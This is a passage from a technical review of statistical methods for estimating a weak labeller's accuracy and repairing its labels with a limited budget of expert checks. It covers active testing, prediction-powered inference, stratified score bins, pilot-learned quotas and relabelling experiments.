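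The correction also changes which items are worth a gold label. An item's best selection probability is now proportional to the size of its residual, the part inside the outer brackets. Suppose the task is yes-or-no, λ is 1, and the proxy disagrees with the supervisor on 10% of the pool.

| Weak label | Proxy | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Disagrees | 0.1 |
| Right | Disagrees | −0.9 |
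| Wrong | Agrees | 1.1 |

The two large residuals belong to items that the proxy predicts incorrectly. When the proxy correctly predicts an error, the correction already accounts for it, so a gold label adds little to the estimate.

Nobody knows in advance which row an item belongs to, so the program uses the surrogate to estimate the size of the residual. Suppose the proxy disagrees with the weak label on one comment, and the surrogate estimates a 90% chance of error. On another comment, the proxy agrees with the weak label, and the surrogate estimates a 5% chance. The √p rule would draw the first comment about four times as often as the second. With the proxy correction, the program draws them almost equally often. The first comment is a much better choice for repair, so a more efficient estimate can mean fewer corrections.

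The tests use tables of numerical data, with squared error as the loss, and image classification, with cross-entropy as the loss. Each test has a budget of 500 labels and is repeated 1,000 times. The new method had a lower median squared error than random sampling and LURE in almost every case. One exception was an image dataset with 200 classes, on which the version with λ = 1 only matched random sampling. On CIFAR-10, the median squared error was 0.0013 for random sampling, 0.0025 for LURE, and between 0.0001 and 0.00017 for the three versions of the new method. On a table of metabolic network data, LURE's error was about 1/30 of random sampling's, and the new method's was between 1/100 and 1/37. The new method's 90% confidence intervals contained the true value in 88% to 90% of runs on these two datasets.

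Interval coverage matters because the median squared error, which most of the active testing papers report, can hide the typical failure of a bad surrogate. A heavily weighted error ruins the estimate in a few runs. Those runs barely affect the median, but they count as misses for the interval.

Neither kind of test directly shows what happens when all the models share a blind spot, though the image experiments come closest. In those, the tested classifier and the surrogate use the same CLIP encoder, a model trained on captioned pictures, and the proxy is a larger CLIP model. LURE did worse than random sampling on CIFAR-10 and on the two harder image datasets. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate predicting the losses poorly. The shared encoder may have made that more likely, but they did not test this. The proxy correction still helped, which suggests that the larger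 model's errors were different enough.

Suppose the team draws 500 items at random from the example pool and uses a proxy that detects 80% of the supervisor's errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its correct labels. The standard error falls from 1.25 to 0.84 points. If the proxy misses every error in the flagged slice, the standard error falls only to 1.15. This shared blind spot removes most of the gain, but the estimate is still unbiased and no worse than without the proxy. Using such a model to choose the items is riskier, as the rise to 3 points showed. In an ablation on four datasets, random sampling with the proxy correction did better than both plain random sampling and LURE, so a team that distrusts its surrogate can still benefit from a proxy. The full method, which also chooses the items, did better still.

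### Filling in the missing losses

The proxy correction keeps the estimate tied to gold labels. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, drop that tie. They use the surrogate to predict the loss of every item in the pool and report the average of the predictions. For accuracy, the estimated error rate is

(1/N) × Σ (1 − surrogate's probability for the weak label of item i)

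where the sum runs over all N items. Gold labels only train the surrogate. Since there are no weights, the program can pick items in any way it likes, including always taking the one with the highest score. The paper's scoring rule favours items where a label would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty and where the expected loss is high. The price is bias, because any systematic mistake by the surrogate goes straight into the estimate.

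In one experiment in the paper, a digit missing from the training data plays the role of an error slice. The researchers trained a classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits with all the sevens removed and then estimated its loss on a pool of 60,000 digits that included sevens. The surrogate started from the same training data, so at first it shared the classifier's blind spot. The researchers retrained the surrogate during the test, and its estimates had a lower mean squared error than those of LURE or random sampling. When they sampled by expected loss alone, they labeled sevens almost exclusively and the surrogate stopped improving on the other digits. With the paper's own rule, they labeled sevens first and then other digits.

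Without retraining, both the surrogate estimate and LURE did poorly at every budget, so it was retraining that repaired the shared blind spot. A seven looks unlike any digit in the training data, which lets a surrogate that measures its own uncertainty detect that it is new. Retraining may not have this advantage on a weakly labelled pool, because comments that a supervisor misreads may look ordinary.

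In a second experiment, the tested models and their surrogates were trained on the same 40,000 images, and the pool came from the same source. The surrogate estimate used no gold labels but beat LURE with up to 50. Kossen and colleagues note that a team may not know whether its pool resembles the training data, and recommend updating the surrogate. In the example pool, a fixed surrogate that expected a 5% error rate everywhere would give an accuracy of 95% whatever the expert found, instead of 91.5%. In the metabolic-network test by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, this kind of estimate had about 80 times the median squared error of random sampling, because the linear surrogate fitted the data badly. With a random forest instead, it did better than random sampling.

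### Sampling by stated uncertainty

Prediction-powered inference uses cheap predictions to estimate a property of the pool, such as the share of toxic comments. It averages the predictions and then corrects that average with gold labels. Write fᵢ for the prediction for item i, Yᵢ for its gold label, πᵢ for its sampling probability, and ξᵢ for an indicator that is 1 if the expert labels the item and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

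(1/N) × Σ (fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ)

Suppose the supervisor labels 2,000 comments in the example pool, or 20%, as toxic. It has missed 400 toxic comments in the flagged slice, and its mistakes elsewhere cancel out. If the expert checks a quarter of the slice and finds about 100 of the missed comments, each correction counts four times. The estimate then averages 24%, which is the true share of toxic comments. To estimate the supervisor's accuracy instead, a team would set Yᵢ to 1 when the weak label is wrong and use the surrogate's estimated chance of an error as fᵢ.

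Prediction-powered inference samples every item with the same probability, while active statistical inference, introduced by Zrnic and Candès, lets the probability vary between items. Kim's variance formula for language-model judges also applies here, so the √p rule is again the best choice when fᵢ is a yes-or-no label from the supervisor. Since the error rates are unknown, the method uses the model's uncertainty instead, such as 1 minus its stated confidence.

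Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show how choosing items by the supervisor's confidence fails. A confident mistake has a small πᵢ, so the expert rarely checks it, but one that is checked counts heavily, which makes the variance very large. If the supervisor is so confident on the flagged slice that each comment there has a 0.5% chance of being checked, while the others have a 5.5% chance, the standard error of the estimated toxic share is about 3 points. It is 1.3 points if every comment has a 5% chance. The 500 labels then have an effective sample size of about 96, meaning they give the same precision as about 96 random labels.

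Their repair starts from a path between the uncertainty rule and uniform sampling. In the version they recommend, the probability is proportional to

π^(1 − ρ) × (uniform probability)^ρ

so ρ = 0 gives the original rule and ρ = 1 gives random sampling. In the example, moving halfway raises the chance for a flagged comment from 0.5% to 1.6% and brings the standard error down to 1.8 points. To choose ρ, the program uses a first batch of gold labels to fit a model of where the errors are, then picks the value with the lowest predicted variance.

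This tuning always returns ρ = 0 if the team also used the fitted error model to set the original sampling rule, because that rule is already the best one under the model. Li and colleagues therefore consider a range of ways the error model could be wrong and choose the ρ with the lowest worst-case variance. They set the width of the range by cross-validation, which tests the choice on held-out labels.

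The tests used a Pew survey about the 2020 US presidential election, census data about age and income, and three text tasks (political leaning, politeness and misinformation) that GPT-4o had labelled with a stated confidence. Each test was repeated 500 times. On the Pew data, sampling by the fitted errors was less precise than uniform sampling when the first batch was small, and more precise as the batch grew. On the text tasks, sampling by GPT-4o's stated confidence often gave wide intervals. The robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative. All three methods reached their 90% coverage on the Pew data, so poor sampling there widened the intervals without making them overconfident.

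Whether this would protect a team from its supervisor's blind spot depends on the first batch. In the example pool, a batch of 100 random labels would include about 10 from the flagged slice, and about 4 of those would reveal errors. That is enough to raise the slice's estimated error rate if the error model can distinguish the slice from other items. If the slice were smaller, or the inputs didn't distinguish it, the error model would miss the problem, and only the allowance for mistakes would protect the team. Li and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to the size of that allowance. Their proof that the method is at least as precise as both alternatives also applies only to large samples. According to Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) give guarantees for limited budgets in a related setting, where items arrive one at a time and the program decides on each before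 the next arrives.

In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) fit a smooth curve from uncertainty scores to sampling probabilities, instead of making the probability proportional to the score. They choose the curve that gives the lowest estimated variance within the budget. For quantities that combine several averages, such as an odds ratio between two groups, their method gives more labels to the group that contributes more of the variance.

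One experiment used chest X-rays to estimate how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients above and below 40. The labeling budgets were 10% to 20% of the pool, with 500 repetitions for each. The effective sample size was up to nearly three times the number of labels bought, and it was higher than with uniform sampling or sampling in proportion to uncertainty. The effective sample size is measured against a baseline that uses no predictions, so the factor of three combines the benefits of using predictions and of choosing which items to label.

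The fitted curve gives any two items with the same uncertainty score the same probability of being labeled. If a blind spot consists of items on which the supervisor is confident, their scores match those of the many items that it confidently gets right. The curve can raise the labeling probability for all of these items, but not for the blind spot alone. The variance calculation may not produce even that increase if it uses f(1 − f) for the squared error, where f is the predicted probability. Ma and Candès mention this simplification for accurate predictions, but f(1 − f) is close to zero for a confident mistake.

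## Replay experiments on adaptive quotas learned from a pilot

Averaging pilot labels with later ones biases an estimate if the pilot's results decide how many labels follow. The simplest case is a rule that sometimes stops after the pilot. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on half the items in one stratum, and the expert checks two random items from it. If both weak labels are right, the team stops buying labels there. Otherwise it buys two more and averages all four.

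A quarter of such pilots find no errors, and the measured error rate stays at 0%. Another quarter find two errors, and the extra labels lower the rate from 100% to 75% on average. The other half find one error and average 50%. The pooled error rate therefore averages 43.75% instead of 50%. The supervisor looks better than it is because extra labels correct pilot estimates that are too high but never those that are too low.

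A biased average can be the better estimate. In this example, its mean squared error is 0.102, compared with 0.125 for an unbiased average of the two pilot labels alone. In *Efficient estimators for adaptive stratified sequential sampling*, Salehi, Moradi and colleagues (2010) also found that their biased estimators, including a type of sample mean, were more efficient than the unbiased ones they compared in simulated surveys of honey producers in Kurdistan and of zirconium on the moon.

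### What automatic scores provide without a pilot

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* tests such designs by replaying archived human judgments. Three of its datasets, AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), HelpSteer3 (2,017) and Chatbot Arena (2,870), record which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, covers 19 question-answering systems that each answered the same 1,000 questions and cited a document as evidence. Five raters judged whether the evidence supported each answer, and the majority view is the gold label. The task is to estimate each system's share of supported answers, which corresponds to supervisor accuracy if the system is treated as the weak supervisor.

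Every item also has an automatic score, the equivalent of a surrogate's guess. For AttributedQA, this is a separate model's probability that the evidence supports the answer. For the preference pairs, the scores come from a Mistral model and a Qwen model. The researchers sorted the items by score into ten bins of equal size and used the bins as strata. Where a dataset had natural groups, such as HelpSteer3's four types of task, they made ten bins in each group. The main budget is a quarter of the pool, or 250 labels for each AttributedQA system, and every pilot label counts towards it.

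The simplest design draws labels in proportion to bin size and needs no pilot. With only 50 labels per AttributedQA system, its mean squared error was 32% to 66% lower than that of a random sample of the same size from the whole pool. On the preference data, with labels for 5% of each pool, the reduction was 6% to 36%. Shuffling the scores among the items at the main budget removed the gain from grouping, so the gain had come from the information in the scores. The comparisons that follow use this proportional design as the reference.

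### When confident scores hide varied outcomes

The researchers next moved labels towards the bins where they expected human judgments to vary most. They predicted each bin's variance from the automatic probabilities and applied Neyman allocation, again without a pilot. These score-only quotas lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, and the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

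The largest gain came on a system called RTR-2. Within each of its five lowest-scoring bins, the human judgments were all the same, so the labels were more useful elsewhere. The largest loss came on a system called Post + reranking. Its top bin had scores of almost 1, so the formula predicted hardly any variance and cut the quota from 25 labels to 5. But the raters had accepted only 77% of the answers in that bin, and the smaller quota made its contribution to the variance of the estimate about six times as large.

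The researchers also made the judges' probabilities more extreme (sharpening) or less extreme (softening) in 27 configurations, made up of the 19 systems and eight set-ups on the preference data. Sharpening raised the mean squared error in 26 of them. Softening lowered the error in 20 and moved the quotas closer to proportional in 25. Softening sometimes helped even when it made the scores less accurate on average, so part of the benefit probably came just from making the quotas less extreme.

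The possible gain from a quota rule depends on the pool. The researchers used the complete human labels to calculate the best possible quotas. These would have lowered the mean squared error by 8% to 69% on AttributedQA but by only 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, which is too little to justify a pilot.

Score-only quotas lowered error for most systems but made it harder to pick the best one. With 250 labels per system, they led to the correct choice in 97.2% of replays, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%. The best system was among those the quotas measured less precisely, with a mean squared error 51% higher than under proportional sampling. A team comparing several candidate supervisors could face the same problem.

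### Three ways to use the pilot labels

A pilot could reveal variation in outcomes that isn't visible in the scores. For AttributedQA, the researchers spent 50 of the 250 labels on a pilot, with five labels per bin. They measured how much the gap between human judgment and score varied within each bin, then used the learned quotas to give more of the remaining 200 labels to bins where it varied more. Because five labels give a noisy measurement, they based the quotas on the square root of the measured standard deviation, which makes them less extreme.

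The researchers then combined the pilot and final labels in three ways. In a bin of 100 answers, five pilot labels enter the estimate as follows.

- **Completion**, the approach of Choi and colleagues, counts the five pilot answers as known and uses the final sample to estimate the other 95.
- **Composite** mixes the completion estimate with the pilot's own average, in proportions fixed before anyone sees the pilot results. If the final quotas turn out to be proportional, it equals the plain average.
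- **Pooling** takes the plain average of all labels in the bin.

The table shows the share of the bin's estimate that comes from the pilot labels, depending on how many more labels the rule buys.

| Method | 10 more labels | 40 more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 5% | 5% |
| Composite | 20% | 20% |
| Pooling | 33% | 11% |

Only pooling lets the pilot's results change the pilot's own weight, which is the source of its bias. Completion and composite are unbiased, but completion makes poor use of the pilot labels. Even if the final quotas are proportional, so that the pilot changes nothing, its mean squared error is higher than that of a single sample by a factor of

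(1 − 50/1,000) / (1 − 50/250) = 1.19

With learned quotas, completion beat the proportional design for none of the 19 systems, composite beat it for one, and pooling beat it for 14. Pooling was biased by up to 1.83 percentage points, and the mean squared errors include this bias.

A bin like the top one for Post + reranking shows how such a bias can arise. If raters accept 77% of the answers in a bin, a five-label pilot contains only accepted answers about 27% of the time. When the bin's scores are also nearly identical, the measured variation is close to zero and the rule assigns very few more labels. If it assigns two, the pooled share of supported answers averages about 93% in those runs, so a bin that the pilot was meant to expose looks safe.

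The 14 gains also look less impressive beside score-only quotas. The researchers ran the same proportional pilot, then used the score-only rule to divide the remaining 200 labels. With pooling, which is unbiased here because the quotas don't depend on any gold label, this beat the proportional design for 17 of the 19 systems and the learned quotas for all 19, so the information from the pilot made the quotas worse. The score-only rule did better this way than when it divided all 250 labels, probably because the proportional pilot guaranteed every bin at least five labels.

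On the preference data, learned quotas with pooling never clearly improved on the proportional design, and in two Chatbot Arena set-ups their mean squared error was about 60% higher. For HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, every pilot had at least one bin with no variation. The researchers had set the rule to fall back on quotas based on bin size whenever that happened, so it never used the pilot results to set quotas.

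### Shrinking the quotas, and what happens to the intervals

Learned quotas are noisy, so the researchers averaged them with quotas that don't depend on the pilot's results. With quotas halfway between learned and score-only, pooling had a lower mean squared error than with score-only quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction of 7.4%. With quotas halfway between learned and proportional, it did better for only eight. The mix with score-only quotas is the best result for learning from a pilot in these experiments, but on the preference data it helped in only one of eight set-ups. The 19 systems also answered the same questions and were scored by the same automatic judge, so they are much weaker evidence than 19 separate datasets.

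An estimate can also have a low mean squared error but a misleading confidence interval. The table gives the range of coverage across the 19 systems for nominal 95% intervals. The third column gives the number of systems for which the design had a lower mean squared error than score-only quotas with pooling.

| Final quotas | How labels are combined | Lower error than score-only | Coverage of 95% intervals |
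|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | Pooling | Reference | 93.75–95.08% |
| Learned | Pooling | 0 of 19 | 75.24–91.22% |
| Learned | Composite | 0 of 19 | 84.97–92.99% |
| Halfway to proportional | Pooling | 8 of 19 | 92.17–94.02% |
| Halfway to score-only | Pooling | 17 of 19 | 88.09–93.54% |

With learned quotas and pooling, the interval for the worst system missed the true value in about a quarter of runs. With the shrunken quotas that gave the best accuracy, intervals still missed the true value in up to 12% of runs, more than twice the stated rate.

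Composite's failure is surprising because both its estimate and its estimated variance are unbiased. The researchers traced the problem to skew in the variance estimates, where a few very large values raise the average. Depending on the system, the median estimate is only 55% to 75% of the true variance, and 27% to 46% of runs produce an estimate below half of it. Most intervals are therefore too narrow, and the few wide ones don't make up for the lost coverage. When the researchers kept the same estimates but used the true variance, coverage rose to between 93.97% and 95.20%.

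Pooling has the same problem and is also biased. Using the true variance raised its coverage only to between 86.76% and 95.06%. Subtracting the bias as well brought coverage close to 95% for every system. In practice, a team can make neither correction, because both require gold labels for the whole pool.

Fixed quotas avoid the bias from the pilot, but they do not guarantee good intervals when a stratum has few labels. With 100 labels for Post + reranking and score-only quotas set in advance, coverage was 85.53%. When a bin has two labels and they agree, its estimated variance is zero, so the interval is too narrow even with fixed quotas. One remedy is to merge small strata. On HelpSteer3 with 100 labels, ten bins in each of the four groups would leave 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each. With Qwen's scores, five bins per group had a lower mean squared error than ten. Another remedy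 is to replace the usual normal approximation. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential stratified inference for the mean*, develop conservative tests for stratified samples of bounded outcomes, such as yes-or-no checks scored 0 or 1. Conservative tests keep the error rate at or below its stated level but usually give wider intervals.

### Active inference against plain strata

The robust version of active statistical inference by Li and colleagues also spends labels on a pilot. It had a lower mean squared error than uniform sampling after the same pilot for 18 of the 19 systems. It did better than proportional sampling from ten score bins for only four systems, while a version of the original method with a strict budget limit did so for seven.

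The first comparison measures how much choosing items selectively adds within the method. The second measures how much the whole method adds over sorting the items by score, which is the choice a team faces. Some of the earlier evidence for item-level methods comes only from comparisons with random or uniform sampling, so a simpler method may achieve part of the reported gain.

The robust method also limits spending only on average, and it bought more than 250 labels in about 48% of runs. The excess was small, and the researchers found the same count of four after allowing for it. But a team with a strict budget would have to stop sampling early, which changes the sampling probabilities that the estimate relies on.

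The researchers also tried LURE inside the score bins, keeping the quotas fixed. One version favoured the items with higher scores in each bin. With proportional quotas on AttributedQA, its mean squared error was between 5% lower and 1% higher than with random sampling in the same bins. Another version favoured the items with the most uncertain scores and applied LURE to the gap between human judgment and score. Its error was between 5% lower and 16% higher. Dividing the items into score bins had already captured most of the benefit the scores could provide.

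### Judges inside the estimate

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, reported larger savings from a method that uses a judge's scores to correct the estimate as well as to form strata. In each stratum, the estimate is

λ × (average score in the stratum) + average of (gold label − λ × score) over the labelled items

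and the stratum estimates are then weighted by size. The factor λ can differ between strata, so the method can rely on the judge where it is accurate and ignore it elsewhere. Fisch and colleagues used ten score bins and set the quotas from the judge's confidence. On 2,727 machine-written summaries, 300 gold labels gave an interval as narrow as 600 random labels without any scores.

That comparison counts everything the scores contribute as a gain from the method. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* finds that, after sorting into ten bins, even the best possible λ in every bin would lower the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. The ideal λ is the slope of the gold labels against the scores within a stratum, and in narrow bins the scores explain little of the remaining variation in the labels. Estimating the slopes also adds noise. On the preference data, a fitted correction lowered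 the mean squared error by 5% to 38% without score bins but raised it by 3% to 9% with ten bins, where each slope is estimated from few labels. The saving that Fisch and colleagues report is real, but much of it is probably available from the bins alone.

The saving is also measured in interval width, and a narrow interval is useful only if its coverage holds. Fisch and colleagues prove coverage for large samples and recommend other techniques when performance at small sample sizes matters. In their design, the judge's confidence sets the quotas before anyone sees a gold label, which avoids the bias from reusing a pilot, but the design is still exposed to the Post + reranking failure.

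*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* presents a method that accepts a small bias to reduce variance. In one test, which resembles the weak-supervisor problem, a small Qwen model classifies comments as toxic or not, and a larger Llama model acts as judge. The judge flags a possible error whenever the two disagree, and the method uses these flags to estimate the small model's true error rate. In each confidence bin, the method estimates how often the judge flags real errors and how often it flags correct labels. It limits both rates to a range that the gold labels make plausible, so a few unusual labels can't shift the estimate far. The method lowered mean squared error by up to about 23% compared with the strongest alternative on the toxic comments, and by up to about 30% in a test on unsafe chatbot replies.

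If the limits are fixed and wrong, adding labels shrinks the reduction in variance but not the bias, so the advantage is largest for small budgets. When errors are rare, the false-flag rate matters most. If the supervisor errs on 8.5% of items, a mistake in the assumed false-flag rate biases the estimate about 11 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed detection rate. The method sets its limits using the same gold labels it uses for the estimate, and the supporting theory does not cover that reuse.

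A pilot can also mislead a team about how many gold labels to buy. Kim calculates that if a judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in human ratings, 65 human labels on a pool of 2,000 items are as good as 200 without the judge. If a small pilot gave an estimate of 70% but the true figure were 50%, then by Kim's formula those 65 labels would be only as good as about 126 without the judge. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low figure for the judge's accuracy.

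### From score bins to flagged slices

None of these replays used suspected error slices as strata. Ten score bins can separate good items from bad ones throughout the pool, but flagging one slice for high error leaves all the other items in a single group. In the example pool, sampling the slice and the rest in proportion to size lowers the mean squared error by about 14% compared with random sampling, well below the reductions from score bins on AttributedQA. A team that also has scores from an independent model may gain more precision by using them to sort the other 9,000 items into bins.

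Learning the quotas from a pilot helps even less in that pool, where perfect quotas improve on proportional ones by only 10%. If the team spent 100 of its 500 labels on a proportional pilot and then happened to choose the best possible quotas for the other 400, the estimate with completion would still have a mean squared error about 11% higher than a single proportional sample. Composite would keep a gain of about 8%, but only with those perfect quotas. If the team only wants to measure accuracy, a pilot for a single slice like this one isn't worth running. A pilot is easier to justify when the team also wants to make repairs, which were not counted in any of these experiments.

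Pooling can also make a bad slice look worse than it is. Neyman's rule assigns few labels wherever outcomes don't vary, and a pilot in which every weak label is wrong shows no variation. If the team follows the rule from the start of this section but stops whenever the two pilot checks agree, the pooled error rate in a slice with a true rate of 90% averages 93.6%. If the team instead buys more labels whenever it finds an error, as it would for repairs, the average is slightly below 90%. The effect on the overall estimate depends on the size of the slice. In the example pool, a bias of 2 points inside the flagged slice moves the overall accuracy estimate by 0.2 points, while the same bias outside it moves the estimate by 1.8 points. The large, unflagged part of the pool therefore needs a quota that pilot results can't reduce.

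A flagged slice can add information that the scores lack. If the supervisor and the judge are both confident about the flagged items, those items fall into a top score bin with thousands of correct ones, and a rule based only on scores gives that bin few labels. Making the slice its own stratum prevents this, as long as the team doesn't set the slice's quota from those same scores.

A score bin exists before anyone buys a label, but a team may draw a slice's boundary around the errors it found in its pilot. Pooling and composite are then both biased, because they treat the pilot labels as a random sample of a slice that the team chose for containing those errors. Completion remains unbiased because it counts the pilot items as known, and the final labels are a random sample of the remaining items wherever the boundary lies. Its drawback is that the pilot labels have little weight in the estimate,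 although the corrections they led to stay in the training data.

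## Training experiments: what corrected labels gain

In item repair, each gold label changes at most one item, so an expert who checks 500 items can correct at most 500 labels, or 5% of a pool of 10,000. In the example pool, even spending the whole budget in the flagged slice corrects only about 200 labels, which raises training-label accuracy from 91.5% to 93.5%.

A team can also use the gold labels as evidence for changing labels on items the expert never saw. One check can then improve many labels, so the gain is no longer limited to the items the budget covers. But the team may also change labels that were right.

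### When item repair is too little

Suppose again that the flagged slice contains 1,000 comments about one group, 400 of them toxic, and that the supervisor labels them all harmless. With 250 checks in the slice, the expert corrects about 100 labels. The student trains on 400 toxic comments, about 100 labelled toxic and 300 labelled harmless. If the student follows the majority label among similar comments, it still treats them all as harmless. Even with all 500 checks in the slice, the toxic comments would be split evenly, with about 200 under each label.

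The simplest remedy is to discard the slice's weak labels that the expert has not checked. After 250 checks, the student would train on 250 correctly labelled comments from the slice and lose the other 750, including 450 whose weak labels were right. Whether 250 examples are enough depends on how well the student can already do the task.

Weak labels left in the training set can outweigh the gold ones. In the BiomedCLIP experiment by Xu and colleagues, 1,000 gold labels helped students little more than 10 did, perhaps because even 1,000 were only about 2% of the training set.

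### Changing labels that nobody checked

On a yes-or-no task, a team can flip every weak label in a slice. Flipping corrects the wrong labels but makes the correct ones wrong, so it helps only if more than 50% of the labels were wrong. In the flagged slice, flipping would raise the number of wrong labels from 400 to 600 and lower the accuracy of the whole label set from 91.5% to 89.5%. In a slice of the same size with 90% errors, it would cut the number of wrong labels from 900 to 100, a net gain of 800 correct labels, whereas checking 500 labels individually would correct about 450.

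Flipping a slice's weak labels takes few gold labels. If at least 15 of 20 randomly chosen labels in the slice are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate starts at about 53%, so flipping is probably safe. With 14 wrong, it starts at 48%, which is below half. Only fresh random checks count, as in any test of a slice. Flipping works only when there are two possible answers, because with three or more, knowing that a label is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.

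For milder slices, the team can train a small model, a corrector, on the slice's gold labels and use it to choose which unchecked labels to flip. Suppose the corrector detects 80% of the wrong labels and wrongly flips 10% of the right ones. After 250 checks, 750 items in the slice remain unchecked, and 300 of them have wrong labels. The corrector fixes 240 of these but wrongly flips 45 of the 450 right labels, leaving 105 wrong labels, compared with 300 under item repair alone.

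The same corrector would do great damage outside the slice. Among the other 9,000 items it would fix 360 labels and spoil 855, more than doubling the number of errors there. In general, a corrector improves the labels only if

false-flip rate / detection rate < p / (1 − p)

In a slice with 40% errors, a corrector improves the labels as long as its false-flip rate is below two thirds of its detection rate. At a 5% error rate, the limit is one nineteenth. A confirmed slice therefore shows where a rough corrector is safe to use, as well as where the expert should check. The team has to measure both rates on gold labels that the corrector was not trained on. Of 50 held-out labels from the 40% slice, only about 20 would be errors, so the detection rate would be uncertain by about 9 points.

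### Relabelling the most suspicious items

In most published relabelling experiments, researchers choose items one by one, without looking for slices. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) was motivated by medical imaging, but its main training results use small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has labels from about 51 people. The researchers drew one label at random for each of 5,000 training images and exaggerated people's disagreements until 30% of the labels were wrong.

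They then trained a model on these labels and ranked each image by

(how implausible the model finds the current label) − (how unsure the model is overall)

The first part is the cross-entropy and the second is the entropy. If a model is 95% sure that an image labelled "dog" is a cat, the first part is 3.0 and the second 0.2, so the image gets a high score of 2.8. An image on which the model is split evenly between the two labels scores 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. The rule ranks clear mistakes above ambiguous images because an ambiguous image may need several reviewers before a majority forms. Simulated reviewers supplied the new labels by drawing from the 51 people's answers.

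The researchers relabelled about a third of the training images and tested the students on 50,000 correctly labelled ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Pretrained" means the network first learned from unlabelled images.

| Model that chose the images | Student | Before | After | With clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 64.1 | 68.4 | 73.6 |
| Pretrained | Standard | 64.1 | 70.9 | 73.6 |
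| Standard | Pretrained | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.7 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 78.7 | 80.3 | 80.7 |

Relabelling recovered up to 80% of the accuracy lost to label noise, but for the pretrained student that was only 1.6 points, because it had lost only 2.0. Spending 500 checks in the flagged slice would remove 2 points of label noise. If the accuracy loss were proportional to the number of wrong labels, this might add 0.6 points of accuracy to the standard student and about 0.1 to the pretrained one. This is a rough guide for scattered errors, and a consistent error in a slice can lower accuracy there much more.

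The table compares cleaning labels with leaving them unchanged. Bernhardt and colleagues compared targeted with random choice by counting the new labels each needed to make 90% of labels correct. At the start, 15% of labels were wrong on the photographs and 12.7% on a set of 26,684 chest X-rays. Random choice needed 2.5 times as many new labels as their standard model on the photographs and 3 times as many on the X-rays.

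Correcting more labels did not always produce a better student. Bernhardt and colleagues also tried BALD, an active-learning rule that favours images on which different versions of a model disagree. With the same budget, BALD corrected considerably fewer labels than their own rule, yet the student's accuracy was almost the same (68.3% versus 68.4%). BALD's corrections were presumably more useful for training, although the experiment doesn't establish why.

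A model that has learned a consistent mistake from the weak labels will rate those labels as likely to be correct. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method may leave such errors undetected. In a separate test on 50,000 images with 40% wrong labels, 97.5% of the images their model picked were mislabelled when the errors were spread evenly across classes, but only 86.8% when the errors depended on the image. Both figures are far above the 40% expected from random picking, but the rate could be far lower if a supervisor's errors followed a simple rule that the selecting model had also learned. Bernhardt and colleagues also note that random selection can beat a model's choices when most labels are wrong, as they are in a slice with 90% errors.

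The same test shows that a team needs some gold labels to judge the student. Two classifiers had true accuracies of 69.9% and 65.8%, but the worse one scored higher on the noisy labels, 46.5% to 45.9%. Relabelling the most suspicious 10% of the images made their scores equal, and relabelling 20% put the better classifier ahead by 0.6 points.

### Is checking worth more than labelling something new?

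Using a gold label to recheck an old item leaves one fewer for new items. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, studied this tradeoff with 12,000 crowdworker labels on four language tasks. The first design labels 12,000 examples once each. The second labels 4,000 examples three times each and takes the majority label. The third labels 10,000 examples once each, trains a model, and collects two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the largest loss. The scores below are averages over up to three models and three runs. The last column uses the best available labels for 12,000 examples, ignoring the budget.

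| Task | 12,000 once | 4,000 three times | 10,000 once, 1,000 rechecked | Best labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Logical inference | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Rechecking labels added 0.1 to 0.7 points on the four tasks. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering, so no single gain is convincing, though all four were positive. Little improvement was possible, since even using the best labels for every example added only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

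When the 1,000 examples were chosen at random instead, one of the models did worse on all four tasks than it did with no rechecking. The random rechecks used 2,000 labels that could have gone to new examples. A team with a weakly labelled pool doesn't face that loss, because its other items already have weak labels. The useful comparison for such a team is between targeted and random checks. Targeted checks did better on all four tasks, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

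Chen and colleagues also counted how many of the examples each rule picked on the sentiment task were mislabelled. The share was 60% for the AUM rule and 19% for the Cartography rule, or about 604 and 190 errors in 1,000 picked examples. The model trained afterwards scored 56.5 with AUM and 56.6 with Cartography. Runs vary so much that the experiment can't detect the value of 400 extra corrections among 10,000 examples, and 500 checks in the flagged slice would achieve only half as many.

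When a large model picked the examples to recheck and a small model trained on the corrected data, scores fell by at most half a point. Gold labels collected for one student should therefore keep most of their value when reused to train another.

### When the checker also makes mistakes

The newest of these experiments has no gold labels. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) simulate an annotator who gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, and spend 20% of the labelling budget on having the same annotator relabel suspicious images. They find these images by training a second classifier on the network's internal features. This classifier at first favours images near the boundary between classes, then gradually shifts towards images whose labels disagree with those of similar images.

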